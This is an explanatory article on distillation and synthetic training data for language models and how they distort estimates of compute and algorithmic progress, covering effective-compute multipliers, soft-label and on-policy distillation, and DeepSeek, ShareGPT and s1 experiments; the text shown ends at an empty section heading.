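# Training Language Models on Other Models' Outputs, and What It Does to Estimates of AI Progress

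## How AI progress is divided into compute, algorithms and data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text. People wrote nearly all of the early training text, but a good part now comes from other language models, often stronger than the one being trained. This practice, loosely called distillation, can produce a better model than the same amount of training computation normally would. It also makes AI progress harder to measure, because the standard measurements compare a model's abilities with the computation used to train it.

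Those measurements divide progress into two sources. Models improve partly because developers use more computation each year, and partly because better algorithms and data let developers get more out of each unit of computation. It is not obvious where training on text from a stronger model fits in this division, and understanding why requires knowing roughly how training works and how researchers count the computation it uses.

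### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. English words average slightly more than one token each. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Given some text, the model uses its parameters to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

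The first stage of training is pretraining. The parameters start out random, and the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average of these values is the loss, and after each batch of text the program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss. The network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason because they help with prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this predictor as the source of a modern system's intelligence, which the other training methods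 mostly harness.

After pretraining, many developers add midtraining, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, higher-quality mix with a lot of mathematics, code and long documents. The boundary between the two stages depends largely on each company's conventions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts with good answers, so that it learns to produce similar answers.

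In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a problem instead of imitating an example answer. A grader, such as a program that runs the code or another model, scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training more coarsely, with RL as the whole second stage. It credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, improvements that pretraining loss does not measure.

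The later stages of training add a lot to models' capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their steps before answering. With the pretrained model's perplexity held fixed, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. It is unclear whether the leading companies' closed models behave the same way.

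Developers can use another model's text at every training stage except RL, because those stages work by imitation. In RL, another model can do the grading.

### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or one multiplication. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the approximation that most of the literature uses:

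C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter per token. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, another 4. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

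C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a small training run by the standards of late 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the main public database of training compute, and its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, roughly 500 times as much as that run. Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

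For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N in the formula should include only the parameters in use. The formula fits RL less well, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can train on them, and generating them takes additional compute.

The compute figures are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes, aims to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. When a company doesn't report a number, Epoch AI estimates it by counting operations as above, or from the type of chip and the length of the training run. An estimate graded "confident" has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way; for "likely" the factor is 10, and for "speculative" it is 31. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Errors in compute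 also distort estimates of efficiency. If a developer used three times the compute listed in the database, the model will look three times as efficient as it was.

By convention, the count also excludes the compute used for any larger model that helped produce the training data, as Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

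More compute buys a better model at a fairly regular rate. For pretraining loss the usual formula is a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the finite size of the network and of its training data. Researchers fit the constants to experimental results. Once they have a curve for one training method, they can work out how much compute that method would need to match a model trained another way.

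Suppose the old method needs 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain level of capability, and a new method reaches the same level with 10²⁴. The new method then has a compute multiplier of 4. (Other names for this are "compute-equivalent gain" and "compute efficiency gain".) Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴. If a developer instead spends the full 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method, effective compute rises to 1.6 × 10²⁵, and the model should be as good as one trained with the old method on 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multipliers from separate improvements multiply together as long as the improvements do not interfere with each other, so a second improvement with a multiplier of 1.5 would bring the total to 6.

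Most multipliers are small. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the frequent ones at about 1.2, the occasional ones at about 2 and the rare large ones at about 10. Josephson's team added three well-known techniques to a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and got a combined multiplier of about 3.5. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a multiplier of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7) for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

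*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company might calculate the multiplier. The company trained its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it estimates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a multiplier of a little over 3. The calculation doesn't depend on why the 2026 model did better, so a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a purchase of better data would give the same multiplier if they raised the score by the same amount.

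A multiplier can also change with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A multiplier stated without a scale is therefore imprecise, though such multipliers are common in the literature.

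### Software progress as a residual

Outside the companies, almost nobody can rerun last year's methods at full scale. Researchers work backwards from public models instead. They collect each model's training compute, release date and test results, work out how much of the improvement the growth in compute accounts for, and attribute the rest to software. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this in one line:

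capability = k × log(F) + b

F is training compute, and k is the gain in capability for each step up in log(F). The paper estimates k from families of models that one developer trained in several sizes with one recipe (three generations of Meta's Llama), so that compute is the main thing that differs within a family. Then b is whatever one has to add to make the equation come out right for a given model. If two models are equally capable, k × log(F₁) + b₁ = k × log(F₂) + b₂, which rearranges to

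F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k)

A difference in b therefore converts into a compute multiplier. The paper's averages, k = 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, give a multiplier of about 6 per year.

The 2024 paper does much the same with the scaling law. Ho and colleagues multiply the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D) by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, and fit the rate of growth to the data. They measure progress as the trend over time that the raw numbers of parameters and tokens do not explain. Economists measure productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not account for. Both methods share a weakness, because nobody observes the unexplained part directly.

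A high b can have several causes. The developer may have found a better architecture, filtered the web text more carefully, or chosen training data that happens to resemble the benchmarks. The estimate of F may be too low. A stronger model may also have written some of the training text. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effect of better data from that of algorithms that make better use of the same data.

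The residual is usually called algorithmic progress, even though it includes gains from better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, for example, puts algorithms, data quality and training techniques under one heading and notes that the gains are "often called algorithmic progress". Ho, the lead author of both papers, now thinks that label is "a bit of a misnomer", since most of the gain may come from data. "Software progress" is a safer term for the whole, which leaves "algorithmic progress" to mean improvements in architecture, optimiser and training method. The difference between the two can be large. In small training runs, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a multiplier of 12.0 from six years of better data and 3.7 from six years of better model design. They did not investigate synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote or rewrote.

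### Where a borrowed gain belongs

Suppose the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model keeps last year's architecture and training method and changes only the training text, some of which now comes from another company's stronger model. The new model performs as well as one trained with last year's methods and text using 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its training run used 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the multiplier is 4, and the gain is counted as software progress by default.

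When a model improves because it was trained on text from another developer's model, the gain could be counted as data, since only the training text changed. It could also be counted as compute, since the text was useful only because the other developer had used a great deal of compute to train the model that wrote it. The case for counting it as algorithms is the weakest, but anyone who reads a figure for "algorithmic progress" will assume the gain came from better algorithms.

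The choice matters because a better optimiser helps every developer and can carry the leader past all existing models, while text from a stronger model mostly helps a developer reach a level that the stronger model has already reached. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that the definition of effective compute breaks down for this second kind of gain. If nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets a smaller run get close to the best existing model. A multiplier should also let a run of 10²⁵ FLOP surpass that model, which distillation does not do. In the example, the follower does gain a multiplier of 4, but the leading company may gain nothing. The multiplier therefore counts towards catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some earlier model already had. It may not count towards frontier progress, which is improvement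 beyond all earlier models.

Forecasters care about the residual because they extrapolate it. For example, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete as a function of training compute and algorithms, and examine how it would change if compute grew more slowly. Others use the residual to judge how soon a capability will spread from the first company that has it to developers with far smaller budgets. For this purpose, published rates range from about 3× per year to the 60× suggested in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

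## What counts as distillation

People use "distillation" for several practices that differ in what the student model takes from its teacher, and whether a gain is borrowed depends on that difference. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on the later stages of training, separates two meanings. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens. In the everyday sense, a weaker model trains on a stronger model's outputs, which is what people mean when they say that Chinese developers distil GPT or Claude.

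### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out the technical method, soft-label distillation, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to move the abilities of a large network, or of many networks averaged together, into one small enough to serve to users. A trained classifier gives some probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone leaves out. In their example, a network will almost never mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

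For each possible answer the network produces a number called a logit, z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities become large enough to affect training. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at the same temperature, the soft-label loss is

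L_soft = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

and it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can follow. The teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 3, 1 and 1.

| Next token | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.576 |
| Sydney | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.212 |
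| cheese | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.212 |

At T = 2 the loss is 0.665 × 0.551 + 0.245 × 1.551 + 0.090 × 1.551 = 0.886, and a perfect match would reduce it to 0.832. The slope of the loss for each student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, so a training step raises "Canberra" and "Sydney" and lowers "cheese". Training on only the correct answer would have lowered "Sydney" and "cheese" equally, because the student currently rates them the same, so it would not have taught the student that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake.

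When the correct answers are available, Hinton and colleagues add the ordinary loss on them:

L = α T² L_soft + (1 − α) L_hard

L_hard is that ordinary loss, computed at T = 1. α sets the balance between the two losses, and putting most of the weight on the soft labels worked best. The factor T² compensates for the gradients of the soft loss, which shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance.

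"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports tests of the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained normally. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers corrected a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the correction using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

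*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) applied soft labels to a language model. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, but its output is still a probability for every token. The student had 66 million parameters, 40% fewer than BERT's 110 million, and scored 77.0 on a set of nine language tasks, 97% of the teacher's 79.5.

Writers often say that DistilBERT needed only 3% of the compute, but this figure compares it with RoBERTa, which was not its teacher, so it doesn't measure what distillation saved. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and compared this with RoBERTa's 1,024 chips for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. The ratio is 2.9%. Ho's essay for Epoch AI, for instance, instead gives the figure as a share of BERT's own training budget and infers a saving of thirty to forty times.

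Besides training DistilBERT on BERT's probabilities, Sanh and colleagues copied every second layer of BERT into it before training began, which a developer who can see only a model's answers can't do. Starting from random parameters instead lowered DistilBERT's score on the language tasks by 3.69 points, more than the 2.96 points lost by dropping the soft-label loss.

### Training on the teacher's text

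Soft labels require the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, but companies that sell access to a closed model through an API (an interface for other people's programs) generally return only the text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, therefore describes today's distillation as a form of synthetic data. The developer sends prompts to the stronger model and trains the student to predict its answers.

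Matching a teacher's probabilities is closely related to fine-tuning on its answers. In principle, the student should match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer, but there are far too many answers to sum over. Lambert shows that if one answer from the teacher is used in place of all of them, the loss becomes that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on that answer, so no special training code is necessary.

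Sampled text gives the student less detail than soft labels do. In the example, the teacher writes "Canberra" 87% of the time, and each answer arrives as a plain label. A soft label shows at once that the teacher gives Sydney about seven times the probability of cheese, but a developer would have to sample the same prompt hundreds of times to learn this from text. The quantity of text makes up for the lost detail. Stanford Alpaca, a well-known 2023 dataset, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens by Lambert's count, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average rose from roughly 190 tokens per prompt to 8,300 because the newer dataset includes reasoning traces, the written-out steps of a reasoning model.

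Providers of closed models now tend to hide reasoning traces. According to Lambert, developers who want traces have turned to open-weight models, which show them in full, or to prompts that get a closed model to output its hidden trace. A closed model's provider has a log of the requests and the accounts that made them, but can't see what the customer later did with the answers. If the teacher is an open-weight model running on the student developer's own machines, no outsider has a log.

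### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student trained on finished answers sees only text that the teacher wrote. In use it has to continue its own text, and after a small mistake it may face a situation it never saw in training, where another mistake is more likely. Lambert borrows a result from imitation learning. If the student errs at a small rate ε per step, the total loss over L steps can grow as εL². If the teacher corrects the student along the student's own path, the loss grows only as εL, so doubling the length of an answer doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it. Lambert calls this more of an analogy for language models, since a differently worded token isn't necessarily an error.

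On-policy distillation puts the idea into practice. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher, without writing anything, computes how probable it would have found each token. The objective is to minimise, over the student's own attempts, the average of

log q(token) − log p(token)

with q again for the student and p for the teacher. Each token therefore earns a reward of log p − log q. If the student in the example writes "cheese" (at T = 1), the reward is −1.90. For "Sydney" it is +0.10, because the teacher rates Sydney slightly higher than the student does. The student gets feedback on every token, where ordinary RL often gives one grade for a whole answer.

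The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and in the method's usual form both models must split text into tokens in the same way. Models from different companies rarely do, which is partly why the method is common within one developer's family of models. Lambert's examples include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. For models like these, separate groups can train specialist teachers, such as one for mathematics and one for code, and then distil them all into one student.

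### Grading, rewriting and filtering

A stronger model can also shape the training data without answering any of the prompts. It can grade the student's attempts during RL, rewrite documents more clearly, or filter the bad parts out of a large collection. Interconnects describes most distillation as this sort of benign processing, in which a developer has a model process many tokens to get a few good ones for training.

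Much of the appeal of using a model as a grader is its low price. Lambert estimates that a human judgement of which answer is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, and a model's judgement less than a cent. For open-ended tasks, the grader often works from a rubric, which is a checklist written for one prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric may require exactly five, each from a different culture. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against rubrics.

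Rewriting fits the definition of distillation, since the student learns to predict words that the teacher chose. Grading and filtering fit it badly. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and the student produced that answer itself. Filtered training text may still be written entirely by people. Grading and filtering are better called synthetic data, or AI feedback, with "distillation" kept for cases where the student imitates the teacher's text or probabilities. They can still influence the student, however. Models used as judges tend to favour their own writing, for example, so a student may drift towards the grader's style without seeing any of the grader's text. Such influence would be very hard to find in the student's training text.

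### Distilling one's own model

Companies also do all of this with their own models. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's statement that leading developers "routinely distill their own models" to make smaller and cheaper versions. A developer that owns the teacher has access to the teacher's parameters, output probabilities and hidden reasoning traces, and doesn't violate another company's terms of service by using them.

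The teacher model may never be released. Interconnects reports that leading companies keep some models internal just to generate synthetic data, and Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Outsiders who compare such a student's performance with only its own training compute will find it surprisingly efficient. A student can also outperform the public version of its teacher. Lambert thinks Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Opus for a time in good part because it was distilled from unfinished versions of Opus.

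One variant, self-distillation, uses no stronger model. Cursor used it as part of the training for its coding model Composer 2.5, which it built on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. A judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model with the hint then served as the teacher for the same model without it. Lambert presents this as a way forward for developers at the frontier, who have no stronger model to copy. A technical report's mention of distillation therefore doesn't prove that the gains came from another model.

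### Chatbot answers on the web

Cases are harder to classify when nobody set out to distil anything, or when nobody knows where the text came from. One could classify them by the developer's intent, by the amount of teacher text, or by that text's causal effect, meaning how much weaker the student would be if other text had replaced it. The causal effect is what matters for estimates of progress, though intent matters more in a dispute over whether someone broke a contract.

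The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model on which DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), the DeepSeek team states that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. The team denies deliberately adding OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pretraining. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers also told peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

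Outsiders can check little of this. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a zero for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because DeepSeek does not fully describe the steps from V3 to R1. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) prints an exchange in which R1 identifies itself as "an AI developed by OpenAI", but a model could learn to say that from scraped web pages as easily as from deliberate copying.

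The amount of chatbot text doesn't determine whether training counts as distillation either. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of V3-Base's training data was chatbot answers, but the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If one token in a thousand came from a chatbot, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, more than all of OpenThoughts 3 and well over a thousand times as much as Alpaca. Yet people call training on Alpaca distillation, and hardly anyone would use the word for training on a web crawl.

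The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the one useful experiment on the causal effect of training on other models' outputs. The experiment applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so its training data couldn't contain o1's reasoning. After RL, the model solved 22.3% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while the version its makers had fine-tuned in the usual way solved 7.9%. So a model can learn to reason through RL without training on o1's traces. The experiment doesn't rule out help from older chatbots, whose answers were widespread on the web by 2024, and it doesn't estimate how much V3-Base gained from them. DeepSeek would have to train V3-Base again without the chatbot pages to measure that.

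Intent is a sensible test for whether to call this practice distillation. If DeepSeek's account is right, "unintended exposure" is a better name. The gain could still be borrowed, depending on how much of it the exposure caused. Nearly every developer that trains on recent web pages, including the leaders, also gets this kind of exposure, so it doesn't distinguish followers from leaders.

### Annotators and students of students

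If a developer pays people to write example answers and some of them paste in a chatbot's, the student learns from the chatbot's text exactly as if the developer had asked for it. That causal effect makes this distillation, even if the developer intended to buy human writing, and labeling the dataset as human-written would be wrong. If an annotator only looks up a fact with a chatbot and then writes the answer, the teacher contributes whatever the annotator would otherwise have got wrong or left out. That may be close to nothing for a simple question and nearly everything for a hard proof. The share of chatbot-assisted answers affects the size of the effect but isn't enough to calculate it.

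A dataset can also come from a model that was itself a student, as DeepSeek documents for R1. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by RL, rewarding correct answers and giving it no example answers to imitate. It then sampled R1-Zero's reasoning on thousands of prompts and kept the readable traces that ended in a correct answer. Annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these few thousand examples as the first step towards R1. It later used R1's outputs to train smaller models.

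Fine-tuning on so little text had a large effect, which a token count would not have shown. In the main text of the *Nature* paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero's score on the same 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. Fine-tuning V3-Base on the few thousand examples alone brought it to 59.0%, about 70% of the way from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If V3-Base was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, those models contributed indirectly to every model in this chain. But most of the reasoning ability seems to have come from DeepSeek's RL training of R1-Zero, which used mostly DeepSeek's own compute. When each model in a chain is trained on the previous one's outputs, causal effect still determines what counts as distillation, but it has to be traced separately for each ability to the model that first acquired it. The last developer's intent is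 a poor guide, because that developer may not know where the data originally came from.

The practices also differ in how much an outsider could later verify:

| Practice | What passes to the student | Access needed | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label distillation | Probabilities for every possible token | The teacher's full output probabilities, usually through its parameters | The developer's own files |
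| Training on sampled text | Answers, and reasoning traces where visible | An API, a chat window or an open-weight model | Provider's logs if the teacher is closed; otherwise only the developer's files |
| On-policy distillation | A score for each token the student writes | The teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and usually a shared tokenizer | The developer's own files |
| Rewriting | The teacher's wording, with content from the source | Same as for sampled text | Same as for sampled text |
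| Grading and filtering | Judgements of quality | Same as for sampled text | Provider's logs if the teacher is closed; little or no trace in the training text |
| Distilling one's own model | Any of the above, and sometimes copied layers | Ownership of the teacher | Internal files only |
| Unintended exposure | Whatever chatbot text is on the crawled pages | None | The crawled pages, mostly without a label |

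## How capability passes through text, and where it stops

DeepSeek needed only a few thousand worked examples to bring V3-Base most of the way to R1-Zero's score in mathematics. That is far too little text to teach a model mathematics, but it was enough because V3-Base had learned most of the mathematics in pretraining and R1-Zero's training had already done the hard part, finding what kind of reasoning leads to right answers. Other abilities are much harder to transfer through text, and an experiment from 2023 seemed to show that hardly any of them transfer.

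### Copying the result of a search

A model that learns by RL has to find good solutions itself. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek took 32 questions at each step and had the model attempt each one 16 times. Over 10,400 steps that makes about 5.3 million attempts. The method, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes in detail, compares the 16 attempts at a question with one another. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a right answer earns r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0. Each attempt then gets a value called its advantage:

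Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage, A, is positive and less probable if A is negative. If one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26. All the tokens in an attempt share one value, so a pointless detour in the correct attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

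On hard problems, most groups of attempts contain no success. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the student picks the right continuation a quarter of the time at each step. It then solves the problem in one of every 1,024 attempts on average, and a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one success.

A trace from a teacher that can solve the problem removes the student's need to search for a solution. The student gets a correction at every token, and DeepSeek's mathematical examples average about 6,100 tokens. If fine-tuning on such traces raises the student's chance of getting each step right from a quarter to three quarters, it solves the problem 24% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, but a moderate improvement at each one can still multiply into a very large improvement overall. RL also becomes practical, since 99% of groups of attempts now contain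 a success.

Traces include failed approaches and the moments when a mistake is noticed, which most human writing leaves out. A textbook, for example, prints only the final proof. DeepSeek argues that human solutions make poor training targets because they skip the reflecting and checking that a model needs to learn. R1-Zero developed these habits during RL. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, and "wait" was almost absent until about step 4,000. A student model trained on finished traces gets examples of these habits from the start.

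However, the student must already be able to carry out the individual steps. A trace that factorises an expression helps a model that knows algebra but needs to learn when to factorise. How much the student already knows explains many of the experimental results.

### The 2023 experiment: style without ability

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations users had posted on the website ShareGPT, and added about 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from public chat servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this text.

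In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers from a model trained to imitate ChatGPT as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitation models did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

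The students had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, the student explained a reinforcement learning technique in the same confident, orderly layout as ChatGPT, but the explanation was entirely wrong. Raters who don't know the subject can easily miss such an error.

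The same researchers also tried a narrower kind of imitation. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, similar to those in the Natural Questions benchmark, and fine-tuned LLaMA on these alone.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B, Natural Questions (%) | LLaMA 13B, Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

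ChatGPT scored 31%, so the larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between it and its teacher. Six thousand questions could hardly have taught it the answers to a broad trivia test, so it more likely learned to retrieve facts it had picked up in pretraining and state them briefly. Gudibande and colleagues interpreted fine-tuning in general in a similar way. They also warned that a student trained to repeat facts it doesn't know may learn to guess, and concluded that open models would improve mainly through better pretraining.

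### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

Two years later, DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, without RL, on 804,745 examples totaling about 4.3 billion tokens. Roughly three quarters of the examples were mathematics and code. The reasoning traces came from an intermediate version of R1, which had been through one round of RL but not the last stages of training. DeepSeek sampled several traces for each prompt and kept only those with correct answers.

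The table compares these students with their teacher and with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone. AIME 2024, the source of the earlier scores, is a mathematics competition with 30 problems for strong American high-school students. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

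| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Teacher, intermediate R1 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
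| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

In the most informative comparison, DeepSeek ran RL on a 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps, and a distilled student of the same size still beat it by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. A small model can evidently learn better reasoning from a larger model's outputs than it finds through its own RL. But the student's score also depended on DeepSeek's RL on a 671-billion-parameter model, so any estimate of the compute saved has to include that training.

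The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the 32-billion-parameter student at 72.6% on AIME 2024 in one table and at 58.3% in a later one, which draws on other evaluations. The test has only 30 problems, so settings such as the number of attempts and the length limit affect the score a lot. The gap between distillation and RL is less affected by such differences, because DeepSeek tested both models itself and the student scored higher on every benchmark DeepSeek reported.

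### One thousand examples

Muennighoff's team wanted to know how few examples would be enough. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either the 7-billion or the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could already solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

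The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The researchers then tried a method that needs no training. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, they suppressed the stop marker and appended the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. With this method, the model solved 17 of the AIME problems, compared with 18 for its teacher.

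The choice of questions seemed to matter more than their number. Training on a thousand random questions from the same pool gave 11 correct answers, and training on a thousand chosen only for variety gave 8, no better than the untrained model. Training on all 59,000 gave 16 but took more than fifty times the compute. But differences of a few problems are within the noise. The confidence interval for the full set's score relative to that of the selected thousand runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

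Only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the thousand examples were correct, which is evidence against the idea that the student was learning solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's trillions of pretraining tokens already included a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same model, treats this as established. The result fits the hypothesis well, but the experiment didn't examine Qwen's pretraining data. If that data included a lot of text from other models, part of the ability that fine-tuning activated also came from other models, during pretraining.

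### Why the results changed

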